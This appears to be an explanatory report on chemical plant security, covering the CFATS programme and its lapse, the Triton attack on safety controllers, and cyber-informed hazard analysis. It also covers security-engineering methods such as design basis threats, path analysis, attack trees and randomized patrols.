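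Opponents, including much of the chemical industry, reply that making one site safer can move the danger elsewhere. A plant that uses 100 tonnes of chlorine a year and keeps up to 50 on site needs two deliveries a year. If it keeps only 5, it needs twenty, and each one takes a toxic load along public roads or railways. A water company can switch from chlorine to bleach, but the factory that makes the bleach needs chlorine. A substitute may also be less toxic but more flammable. Opponents doubt that security officials can weigh all this for thousands of different processes, and think the engineers who run each plant could do it better.

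The disagreement is mostly about whether a regulator can judge the total risk, including transport and suppliers, well enough to overrule a company. That judgment would be easier for a large tank in a city than for a complicated process with no obvious substitute. Smaller stocks also help less against theft, because a thief needs only a small part of what a site holds. Cutting a store from 500 drums to 50 would greatly reduce the damage from a fire but might leave more than enough for a bomb. To protect against theft, a site has to replace the chemical entirely or keep guarding it.

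CFATS fell between the two positions. DHS couldn't require companies to adopt a safer process, but it gave them a reason to do so by basing each facility's tier on the consequences of an attack.

### Vetting the staff

Fences don't keep out employees who have passes, so CFATS required high-risk sites to have anyone with unescorted access to dangerous chemicals or critical equipment checked against the federal terrorist watchlist. Companies can run criminal and credit checks themselves, but only the government can search the watchlist. Vetting began at the highest-risk sites in December 2015 and extended to all other high-risk sites in 2019.

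GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes four ways for a site to comply. It could send names to DHS, rely on another DHS vetting programme, read a transport worker's identity card electronically, or have a guard look at a badge from a federal scheme that vets its holders. The last was the weakest, since a guard may not spot a badge that is forged or out of date. The transport card also had problems at the ports and other maritime sites that use it, where GAO counted 83 violations in Coast Guard inspection records for 2019 to 2024, such as people entering secure areas unescorted, and 888 lesser deficiencies.

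DHS vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. The scheme cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 for each match. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but a match shows only that the government already suspected someone. The scheme couldn't detect an insider whom nobody suspected. It may also have deterred people who knew a site would check their names, and the 13 matches don't include them.

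### The lapse

The law behind CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the Senate adjourned without taking up the bill. One senator's objection can stop a bill that needs unanimous consent, and the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes Senator Rand Paul's complaint that the programme burdened businesses, kept new ones out of the market and duplicated the work of other agencies. The last point had some merit, since GAO had found in 2021 that six of eight other federal chemical security programmes had some requirements that overlapped with CFATS. GAO had also found that the exemptions from CFATS left possible gaps.

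By then the programme belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS. Four months after the lapse, CISA's head of chemical security estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals without the agency's knowledge (Murray, 2023, *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*). Before the lapse, inspectors made about 160 visits a month and found security gaps on more than a third of them, so hundreds of gaps had probably gone unnoticed since.

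Murray also thought that vetting would probably have caught someone on the watchlist in those four months, but that is less certain. Vetting produced 13 matches between December 2015 and July 2023, or about one every seven months. At that rate, the chance of at least one match in four months is about 43%. If all 13 came after the scheme expanded in 2019, the chance is about two-thirds. Both figures assume that suspects apply for jobs at a steady rate, but more of them might have applied once the checks stopped.

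*National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* reports a survey by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group. In it, 75% of companies called the vetting important to security, and 56% said they had no adequate alternative. Companies also expected to consider changing their stocks of the listed chemicals if the lapse continued, which is further, though weak, evidence that the rules had influenced how much they kept.

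Congress had not restored the programme when GAO reported in September 2026, more than three years after it lapsed. Senator Paul now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), which is about a different security law.

CISA still offers voluntary help through its ChemLock programme, but has far fewer people to provide it. Active staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, although authorised positions fell only from 224 to 207. CISA has stopped most on-site assessments, and company representatives told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. GAO spoke to only six companies and three trade associations, but CISA officials agreed that losing the vetting was the most serious problem.

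Nobody has measured how much security the country lost when CFATS ended. CISA has not assessed the effects, and GAO judged the old inspection data too unreliable to use. CISA last completed a documented risk assessment of the chemical sector in 2015. It finished a draft of a new one in February 2025, then put it on hold while the administration reviewed the policy that had called for it.

GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for the authority if necessary. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. It said ChemLock and its other existing work were enough, and asked GAO to close the recommendation as implemented.

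## Which process safeguards survive an attacker inside the control system?

An attacker could cause a chemical release without entering the plant, because computers run most of the process. A control system reads the sensors, moves the valves, updates the operators' screens and sounds their alarms. The safety instrumented system (SIS) is meant to be separate, but it often runs on programmable controllers too, and many companies link the two. Someone who gets into both can cut off a reactor's cooling, freeze the screens at their last normal readings and block the automatic shutdown.

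Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, advise analysts to give "no or low credit" to any safeguard an attacker could reach. Here is what that does to the pressure vessel from the LOPA example, if the attacker controls both systems:

| Layer | Against chance | Against the attacker |
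| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control | fails once in 10 years | fails when the attacker chooses |
| Operator's response to the alarm | PFD 0.1 | PFD 1 |
| Automatic shutdown | PFD 0.01 | PFD 1 |
| Relief valve | PFD 0.01 | PFD 0.01 |
| The vessel bursts | once in 1,000,000 years | in 1 attack out of 100 |

Only the relief valve still works, because it is a spring and a disc with no computer in it. If it has isolation valves and the analyst gives it the more cautious probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, one attack in ten bursts the vessel. A second programmable shutdown would greatly improve the figures in the middle column, but not those in the right-hand column if the attacker could reach that shutdown too.

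### Triton, 2017

In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi refinery and petrochemical plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh. The attackers were in the company's office network by May. In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the attack, says they crossed into the plant's own network through a badly configured boundary.

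The attackers' malware, Triton, worked on one model of safety controller running a narrow range of software versions. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says it was meant to give them complete remote control of the safety instrumented system (SIS). The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they aimed to make the plant run unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally".

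In early June the malware accidentally tripped one safety controller and stopped the refinery for a week. Engineers checked for mechanical faults but not for a cyberattack. They blamed the shutdown on a malfunction and restarted the plant. On 4 August six controllers tripped, and the plant was down for another ten days, which cost it about $938,000 in revenue. This time investigators found the attackers' tools on an engineer's workstation.

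Nobody was hurt, mostly because the attackers had made mistakes. The FBI attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware. Each controller has redundant processors, and when a check found that their code didn't match, the controllers brought the plant to a safe state. Malware without those bugs might have passed the check. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have since confirmed in test environments what Triton can do. E&E News reports that because the attackers had access to the safety system, investigators concluded that they had also breached the control system. If so, they could have started an accident and disabled the shutdown meant to stop it.

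The June shutdown was a failed attempt by attackers who then had two more months to work on their malware, but it would have counted in the plant's failure statistics as a false trip, which is a safe failure. After August they broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 the attackers researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. LOPA rests on the assumption that a hazard learns nothing from a failed attempt, which was clearly wrong here.

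The security firm Mandiant, cited by Jeffries and colleagues, found that the attackers were in the office network for at least a year before they reached the SIS. Analysts suspected a government because the malware was expensive and offered no way to make a profit. The United States has since blamed a Russian state research institute and indicted one of its programmers, though no court has tested the charges.

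The FBI mostly recommends physical barriers to protect digital equipment. It advises companies to keep the SIS on an isolated network, send its data out through a one-way gateway, and lock the controllers in cabinets. It also advises them to audit the physical keys that switch a controller between running and accepting a new program, and to set an alarm that shows when a key is in the programming position. According to Jeffries and colleagues, the Saudi plant had not properly separated its safety network, and poor security practices left the controllers open to reprogramming.

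### The security PHA review

A plant that already has a process hazard analysis (PHA) can use it to find the scenarios that an attacker could cause. Marszal, in *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, describes a method called the security PHA review. Marszal heads a consultancy in this field and co-wrote a book on the method. The team assumes that an attacker has taken over the plant's computers, and rereads each scenario in the study:

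1. Could the attacker make the cause happen? A computer can close a control valve, but it can't turn a hand valve that has no connection to it. If the answer is no, the team moves on to the next scenario.
2. Could the attacker disable every safeguard? Alarms and programmable trips are vulnerable, but relief valves, check valves and mechanical overspeed trips are not. If even one safeguard would survive, the team moves on.
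3. If the attacker could do both, how bad is the consequence? The team uses the answer to decide how secure the computers must be, or adds a safeguard that the attacker can't manipulate.

Marszal's example is a reactor that removes impurities from a chemical by reacting it with hydrogen over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so cool hydrogen enters between the beds to lower the temperature. If that flow stops, the next bed gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat. Later injections of hydrogen soon can't remove enough heat, and the vessel and its pipes get so hot that they fail.

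The usual cause of the runaway is a control-loop fault that closes the hydrogen valve. An attacker in the control system could close the same valve, so the team counts the cause as vulnerable. The hazard study lists three safeguards, and the attacker could defeat all of them. Two are operators' responses to alarms, and the attacker could silence the alarms and freeze the flow reading at its last good value. The third is an automatic trip on a programmable controller, and the attacker could hold its output in the normal position.

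If the likely result is a fire that kills one person, the company's risk criteria require security level 2 on a scale of four. The team accepts this because the plant can reach level 2 with familiar measures. If the reactor would instead release a toxic cloud that killed several people outside the plant, the criteria require level 4, which most plants could reach only with difficult and expensive changes. A group of connected equipment, called a zone, must also meet the highest level that any of its scenarios requires, so this one reactor could determine the level required for hundreds of other functions.

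The team therefore looks for a safeguard that the attacker can't reach. Marszal finds no self-contained mechanical device that would stop this runaway, and a stronger vessel wouldn't help because the temperature has no upper limit. The team instead adds an analogue copy of the trip. The existing temperature probe has room for a second sensor, which engineers wire to an analogue transmitter that converts the temperature into an electric current. When the current shows that the reactor is too hot, a relay cuts the power that holds the shut-off valve open, and the valve closes whatever the programmable controller is doing. The team then removes the scenario from its list, and it no longer affects the zone's security level.

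LOPA would give this addition almost no credit, because both trips use the same valve. Suppose the valve has a PFD of 0.009, and each trip's sensor and electronics together have a PFD of 0.001:

| | PFD against chance | PFD if an attacker has frozen the programmable trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmable trip only | 0.010 | 1 |
| With the analogue copy | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The copy reduces accidental failures by 10% and successful attacks by 99%. The 99% figure assumes the attacker can't tell when the valve is stuck.

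The review covers only the scenarios in the original study, which may leave out combinations of faults that an attacker could easily arrange. In *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system*, Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021) start instead from an outcome that an attacker might want, such as a burst separator or a halt in production, and work out which valves and motors the attacker would have to manipulate to cause it. In their case study of an offshore gas compression plant, manipulating a few components, or even one, could have severe effects. This method takes more work than reviewing the original study, but it doesn't depend on what the safety team thought likely.

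### Integrity levels and security levels

The security levels in Marszal's example come from ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. They look like safety integrity levels (SILs), since both run from 1 to 4, but a SIL is a band of failure probabilities, while a security level describes the attacker that the equipment should withstand:

- SL 1: casual or accidental exposure, with no determined attacker.
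- SL 2: someone with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation.
- SL 3: someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial control systems.
- SL 4: someone with the same means and knowledge, extensive resources and high motivation.

Marszal calls these definitions "quite philosophical", and a separate part of the standard turns them into design requirements. The definitions don't include a probability, so an analyst can't multiply them in LOPA. Two SL 2 barriers don't add up to SL 4, because an attacker with the skills to defeat one can probably defeat the other. A security level can also become outdated while the equipment stays in perfect condition. Wright and colleagues warn that protections weaken as attackers develop new abilities, yet companies do most of their hazard analysis early in a plant's design.

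In the security PHA review, the team chooses the security level based on the harm the scenario would do. This makes sense if the most capable attackers concentrate on the worst scenarios, but they may not. In the milder version of the reactor example, where an explosion would kill one person, the plant needs to withstand only a poorly resourced attacker with general skills. The group behind Triton was far more capable, and might well have been willing to attack such a plant.

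### What the standards and laboratories ask for

IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS), has included security requirements since its 2016 edition, a year before the Triton attack. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) quotes the two new requirements. A company must carry out a risk assessment "to identify the security vulnerabilities of the SIS" and design the system to be resilient against the risks identified. According to a presentation from InstMC's *Cyber security in industry an overview of IEC 62443 ISA99*, the company must describe the devices and threats in this assessment, estimate consequences and likelihood, and decide what further protection the system needs.

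The standard refers to three other documents for the method. Cusimano and Gale counted 479 pages in them and found no concise guidance. The requirement also covers only the SIS, but ISAGCA's *Cyber-Related Process Hazard Analysis* (2020), an industry alliance article that draws on Shell's experience, lists other programmable safety equipment with the same weaknesses, including fire-water pumps, sprinklers and ventilation. Britain's safety regulator is adopting ISA/IEC 62443 as its benchmark for the most hazardous sites, according to *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a paper by Capula, which sells services in this area.

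Idaho National Laboratory developed an approach called cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers limit the physical damage a digital attack could do instead of relying only on keeping attackers out. Its researchers showed in 2007 that a cyberattack could destroy a 2.25-megawatt generator. Wyman (2017) recalls that test in *Consider the consequences* and argues for adding protection to the physical equipment because the worst harm occurs there.

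Wright and colleagues apply this approach to six methods of hazard analysis, including LOPA, and conclude that all six assume the safeguards will work and that nobody can alter them. They propose that hazard teams examine information as they already examine flow and pressure, asking what would happen if a reading were false or a command came from someone unauthorized. In LOPA, the analyst would trace what each layer depends on and withdraw credit from any layer an attacker could reach.

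Another proposal, cyber LOPA, keeps LOPA's multiplication and adds probabilities for security failures. It needs reliable data on how often attacks happen and succeed, which plants don't have. Wright and colleagues think analysts should judge attacks by whether they are feasible, and not drop a scenario because it seems unlikely. They offer a framework for companies to develop, but don't report results from any plant that has tried it.

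### What an unreachable barrier is worth

ISAGCA's article recommends that if an attacker could cause a potentially fatal accident and disable every barrier against it, the company should try to add at least one barrier that isn't vulnerable to cyberattack. That barrier can be worth having even if it is much less reliable than a programmable one.

Suppose all of a plant's existing layers are programmable, one accidental demand per century gets past them, and the plant can afford one more layer. A programmable trip with a PFD of 0.001 would allow one accident in 100,000 years, while a mechanical device with a PFD of 0.1 would allow one in 1,000 years. But an attacker who controls the computers would get past the trip every time and past the mechanical device only one time in ten. The mechanical device is therefore the better choice if such attacks happen more often than about once in 900 years.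 Nobody can measure how often they happen, but that threshold is low enough that a plant with a serious enemy should probably choose the mechanical device.

The barrier also has to be strong enough to handle the worst conditions an attacker could create with everything else disabled. The relief system at Institute was not, because its designers had relied on the interlocks. A review that checked only whether an attacker could reach the relief system would still have counted it as a surviving safeguard, so the team needs to check its strength too.

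"Unreachable" here means unreachable through the network. Someone inside the plant can still close the isolation valve under a relief valve or cut the wire to an analogue relay. The investigators in Saudi Arabia did not at first rule out an insider. A trip with no programmable logic may also take its reading from a digital sensor. According to ISAGCA's article, someone could disable a safety function by changing a sensor's settings with a handheld device. That is a good reason for Marszal's copy to use an analogue transmitter.

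Attackers can also get in through suppliers. US prosecutors allege that between 2012 and 2014 Russian intelligence officers hid malware called Havex in genuine software updates for industrial control systems, and infected more than 17,000 devices through this and other methods. An engineer could carry such an update into an isolated safety network on a USB drive. The malware couldn't affect a relief valve, but a plant that relied on isolation alone would be exposed. Wright and colleagues found that none of the six methods they reviewed covers the supply chain.

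Finally, a barrier that prevents an explosion may still give an attacker a way to stop production. Iaiani and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit active safeguards, for example by pushing a process past its limits so that they shut it down. An analogue trip would respond to a real rise in temperature whoever caused it, so an attacker who only wanted to halt the refinery could trigger it repeatedly. Each shutdown would cost money and lead to another risky start-up.

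## How do security engineers design protection without failure probabilities?

Like the team in a security PHA review, security engineers in other fields start by assuming a particular attacker. They then work out what that attacker would have to do, how long it would take and what it would cost. Some of their methods use probabilities, but none needs a yearly frequency of attack.

### Specifying the attacker

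A design basis threat describes the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. Regulators use it for nuclear sites, where attacks are too rare to give a useful frequency and one successful attack could be a disaster. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how to write one.

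The process starts with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators pool what they know about possible attackers, including their numbers, weapons, skills, money and willingness to die. Officials then carry out five tasks:

1. Pick out the attackers who could cause an unacceptable release of radiation and might want to.
2. Sort them into types and describe each type. The description must fit a group that could really exist, so officials can't just combine the worst features of every group.
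3. Adjust the descriptions for policy reasons, such as caution, cost and public confidence.
4. Adapt them to the particular site or transport route.
5. Consult the other authorities and issue the final version.

In the first task, officials are not allowed to exclude an attacker from the design basis threat on the grounds that a site's present security would stop them. If they did, the operator could later remove guards and fences that no longer seemed necessary, leaving the site open to that attacker.

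The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations have included design basis threats since 1979. The current rule, *Purpose and scope* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed". They may come in several groups through several entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. It doesn't give the number of attackers. The IAEA advises states to protect a design basis threat as sensitive information, since an attacker who knew the number would have reason to bring more people.

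The design basis threat gives the operator a definite task, which is to design a system that defeats the attacker it describes. The weakness is in how officials decide how strong that attacker should be. They usually assume a stronger attacker out of caution, but the IAEA also lets them assume a weaker one if protection would cost too much for the benefit. The state takes the main responsibility for anyone stronger than the design basis threat. An operator can therefore meet every requirement and still lose to an attacker whom officials left out partly because of the expense.

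### Delay that counts

Once engineers have specified the attacker, they can use adversary path analysis to check whether the guards would arrive in time. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (International Training Course, 2007), teaching material from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, bases this method on timely detection, the principle that an alarm is useful only if the attacker still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive.

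Suppose saboteurs want to wreck a pump inside a vault, and the guards need eight minutes to reach it after an alarm.

| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes left when the step begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut through the fence | 1 | 15 |
| Cross the yard | 1 | 14 |
| Break open the outer door | 3 | 13 |
| Break through an inner wall | 4 | 10 |
| Open the vault | 5 | 6 |
| Wreck the pump | 1 | 1 |

If the only alarm is on the vault, it goes off with six minutes left, and the guards arrive two minutes late. Fitting an outer door that takes 23 minutes to break open instead of three would not help. The whole attack would take 35 minutes, more than four times as long as the guards need, but the alarm would still go off only six minutes before the saboteurs finished. A vault door that took three minutes longer to break open would leave nine minutes after the alarm, which is enough. Moving the alarm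 to the original outer door would also work, because it would leave 13 minutes.

Most sites have several imperfect sensors. The analyst looks for the critical detection point, the last sensor on the path that gives the guards enough time to respond. Suppose the fence sensor detects an intruder 50% of the time, the outer door's 80% and the vault's 99%. If the outer door is the critical detection point, the vault's sensor doesn't count because the guards would arrive too late. The chance of detection in time is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90%. If guards who arrive in time beat the attackers in 80% of cases, the protection on this path is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% effective. In Lohn's detection model, catching an intruder at any layer but the last stopped the attack, whereas here detection helps only if it leaves the guards enough time to respond.

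The multiplication looks like LOPA's, but the analyst repeats it for every path and rates the whole site by the worst one. If protection on the path through a ventilation duct is 30% effective, the site is rated 30% effective, however good the protection on the others. To find the paths, the analyst draws an adversary sequence diagram, described in the International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*. It shows the site as a series of areas around the target, with every door, wall, fence and duct between one area and the next. A typical site has hundreds of paths in. A thief also has to get out, so 200 paths in and 200 out make 40,000 possible round trips. Analysts search them with software such as Sandia National Laboratories' PathTrace, which looks for the quickest, the stealthiest and the most vulnerable paths.

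The results depend on delay times that are hard to know. Wyss and Hendrickson, also at Sandia, write that the traditional method adds up the times for each task with little regard for uncertainty, and uses worst-case times that are often unrealistic. That makes it very conservative on average, but guards with a small margin can still arrive too late. If the guards are expected to arrive one minute early, and the error in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two minutes, they will arrive in time in only about 69% of attacks.

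Hackers can also change the calculation by disabling sensors before intruders arrive. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) noted that analysts had not modelled such attacks because they had assessed cyber and physical security separately. In the example, disabling the sensors on the fence and the outer door cuts the chance of timely detection from 90% to zero, and an insider with a key may be able to do the same.

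### The cheapest way in

An attack tree extends this search to attackers who could use bribery, trickery or software as well as tools. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each way into smaller steps. Some branches are alternatives, and the attacker will use the cheapest. Others are steps the attacker has to complete together, so their costs add up.

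Here is a small tree, with invented costs, for an attacker who wants to get into a company's server room:

- **Enter the server room: $5,000** (cheapest of three)
  - Force the door: $9,000
  - Use a copied badge and the PIN: $5,000 (sum of two)
    - Copy a badge: $1,000
    - Learn the PIN: $4,000 (cheapest of two)
      - Watch someone type it: $4,000
      - Trick the help desk: $7,000
  - Bribe a cleaner: $6,000

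A door that costs $50,000 to force would add nothing to the cost of getting in, because attackers would choose a cheaper route. A shield over the keypad would help a little. It would raise the cost of watching someone type the PIN from $4,000 to $15,000, so an attacker using the badge route would trick the help desk instead, for a total of $8,000. Bribing the cleaner would then be the cheapest way in, at $6,000, which is $1,000 more than the cheapest attack without the shield.

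The badge and the PIN are two layers, and the effort needed to defeat them is added together, whereas an engineer using LOPA would multiply their failure probabilities. A second lock as strong as the first at most doubles the attacker's effort, and it doesn't help if there is an easier way around both.

The defender also needs to know who the attackers are. A bored student probably won't bribe anyone, while organised criminals may accept the risk of prison. If the contents of the room are worth $5,500 to a thief, the shield is enough to make an attack made only for money unprofitable. Schneier also applied the method to PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Many attacks in the tree, such as recording what the user typed, were cheaper than breaking the encryption. Longer encryption keys would not stop these attacks, although key length was what people worried about.

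Schneier recommends having other people add attacks to the tree, perhaps for months, but admits that everyone may still miss one. If the costs in the tree are right, a forgotten attack can make the true cost of getting in lower than the tree's figure but never higher. The costs also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that estimates often assume that the attacker hires people for each task, and a skilled hacker who works alone may face very different costs. For such an attacker, hours may be a better unit than dollars.

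### Principles for the design

Security engineers use path analysis and attack trees to examine a particular system, but they also have general rules for building one. The best known comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. He said that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about how it works except the key. An army can replace a stolen key in a day, but replacing the whole system might take years.

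Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extended this rule to computers under the name "open design". If security doesn't depend on keeping the design secret, many reviewers can check the design for mistakes without putting the system at risk. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a widely distributed system to stay secret. They noted that some military security engineers agreed that protection shouldn't depend on secrecy but wanted to keep the design secret anyway, because an attacker then needs more resources and is more likely to be noticed. The two positions are compatible, since an engineer can design a vault on the assumption that thieves have the plans and still not publish them.

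Besides open design, the paper's eight principles include least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the access they need for the job. An airline reservation agent, for example, needs to make and cancel bookings but not to print the passenger list. If the system doesn't let the agent print it, someone who bribes the agent or steals their password can't print it either. Supervisors at Institute broke this principle when they left their logins open for operators to use.

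Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in a list of permitted users usually locks out a legitimate user, who soon complains, while a mistake in a list of banned users lets in someone who should stay out, and nobody may notice. Process engineers make the same distinction between a false trip and a hidden dangerous fault.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish protection from preventing mistakes. Many of the most widely used commercial systems of their day could stop a user from accidentally damaging someone else's files, but not from doing so deliberately. Saltzer and Schroeder thought such features should not count as security. By that standard, an interlock that an operator can bypass with an air hose guards well against error but does not protect against sabotage.

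Saltzer and Schroeder were more doubtful about a rule borrowed from physical security: compare the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, called its work factor, with the attacker's resources. A password of four letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second. The work factor is easy to calculate here because the attacker has to search a list of known length, but many mechanisms have no such list. A correctly built access check can't be defeated by guessing, so the attacker has to look for a programming error or wait for the hardware to fail, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

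Saltzer and Schroeder call their eight principles warnings. The principles don't produce a number or determine whether a design is secure. If part of a design violates one, the engineer should look at that part again and either fix it or establish that the violation doesn't matter.

### Random patrols

A defender may have too few guards to cover every target, and attackers can learn the guards' routine by watching. One solution is to randomize the schedule, giving more important targets a higher probability of being guarded. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other sees it and responds. Here the defender commits to a set of probabilities. The attacker can learn these by watching, but can't tell where the guards will be on a given day.

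In a simple example, two airport terminals share one dog team. A successful attack would do 6 units of damage at terminal A and 4 at terminal B. The team always stops an attack at the terminal it is guarding, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible.

| The dog team's schedule | Average damage from attacking A | Average damage from attacking B | What the attacker can expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
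| Always at A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always at B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half the days at each, at random | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A on 60% of days and B on 40%, at random | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

To find the best schedule, let *p* be the share of days that the dog spends at A. An attack on A does damage on the other days, for an average of 6(1 − *p*), and an attack on B does an average of 4*p*. If these differ, the attacker picks the larger, so the defender makes them equal:

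6(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6.

The dog's terminal must be chosen at random each day. If the dog alternated between the terminals, it would spend half its days at each, but the attacker would strike A on a day when the dog was at B and do 6 units of damage. The 60–40 split can be public because the attacker also needs to know today's draw, just as a cipher's design can be public because an attacker also needs the key.

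In this example, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the defender gains nothing extra by committing first. Committing first can help when attackers and defenders value things differently, as real ones do. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes an abstract game in which the leader gets a payoff of 2 when both sides move at once. If the leader instead commits to choosing between two moves with equal probability, the other player does better by switching to a different reply, and the leader's average payoff rises to 3.5.

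Pita and colleagues built a program called ARMOR for the police at Los Angeles International Airport, who had been alternating their checkpoints. In August 2007 it began choosing where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November it also began assigning dog teams to the eight terminals. The police supplied information about each target and about several types of attacker, from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists. The program used this to calculate the best probabilities for each placement, then drew a schedule at random from them. Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint when they had special information, but the program warned them when an override conflicted strongly with its probabilities, because frequent overrides would bring back a pattern.

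In one comparison, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule for a Friday scored 1.37, while six teams sent to terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. ARMOR was built to maximise this score, which is calculated from estimated gains and losses, so the comparison shows the value of weighting the targets only if those estimates are right. After a six-month trial, the police were pleased with the system and had made several arrests at its checkpoints, mostly of people with weapons in their cars. Neither their approval nor the arrests show how many attacks it prevented.

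The method also assumes that the attacker has watched long enough to learn the probabilities. In one sample from Los Angeles, a checkpoint was never used during one shift in the first week but was used 14% of the time in the second. Someone who watched only the first week would have thought that road was always open. With the two terminals above, such a mistake wouldn't hurt the defender, because the average damage is 2.4 wherever the attack comes. But if the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the defender may depend on the attacker making the choice the model predicts.

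### Testing and repair

All these methods leave out attacks that nobody has thought of, so engineers also pay people to look for them. A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, employed to attack a system so that its owner learns of the weaknesses before a real attacker does. The owner decides what the team may know and do, and the team tries to reach a goal and reports which attacks worked. The owner then fixes the weaknesses and has the team try again. US nuclear sites run force-on-force exercises, in which the guards defend the site against a mock attack, and use the results together with simulations to estimate how often the guards would win. In computing, early results were discouraging. Saltzer and Schroeder report that penetration exercises on many different general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting at information they were not supposed to see.

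A red team helps more when it finds the same weaknesses that real attackers would find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and a red team finds 20 of them. If all the flaws are equally hard to find, fixing those 20 makes an attacker's search only 25% longer on average. If those 20 were the easiest to find, fixing them could help far more.

Outsiders also find flaws. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier prepares a fix, and the details are made public later. Publishing the details warns users and puts pressure on slow suppliers, but it also informs attackers, so the finder usually sets a deadline. Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, in 2014 with a 90-day deadline for suppliers.

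A fix, or patch, protects only the machines that have it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Eight weeks later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across Britain, because many organisations had not yet installed the patch. If a company with 1,000 computers patches half of its unpatched machines each week, about 60 are still exposed after four weeks, and an attacker may need only one. Industrial plants are often slower, because engineers may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a controller.

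Engineers therefore have to assume that protection weakens over time even when no part of it wears out. Attackers may have learned a new way to break a program since it passed a security test a year ago, even though the program hasn't changed. For this reason, Sandia's course teaches sites to repeat their evaluation every year or at another regular interval, and the NRC regularly reviews its design basis threats.

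### How much is enough?

A safety engineer could object that none of these methods shows that a system is safe enough. LOPA at least gives a figure to compare with a target, while path analysis and red teams can show only that certain attackers fail in certain ways. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this problem when they called preventing all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement". It is hard to prove that a system meets such a requirement, because someone would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. They also warned that a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around it.

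LOPA has a similar gap, since it covers only the scenarios that analysts thought of. But a valve's failure record includes failures from causes that nobody predicted, and it remains a fair guide to next year's failures. A record of failed attacks is a weaker guide, because someone may invent an attack next year that it doesn't cover.

Another reply is that "safe enough" has no meaning until someone specifies the attacker. Schneier makes this point by asking "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" A design basis threat is an official answer to the first question, and named authorities are responsible for it. This is more honest than inventing a probability. But the officials who choose the attacker must then make the hard judgement, and they have no way to test whether they chose one who was strong enough.

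Some measures also work against attacks that nobody has foreseen. A program that has no access to a file can't leak it, however an attacker takes over the program, as long as the access control holds. Mathematical proof can give more assurance that it will. In 1975 nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws, but in 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the code of a small operating-system kernel called seL4 matched its specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, but not mistakes in the specification, faults in the hardware or an administrator who takes a bribe.

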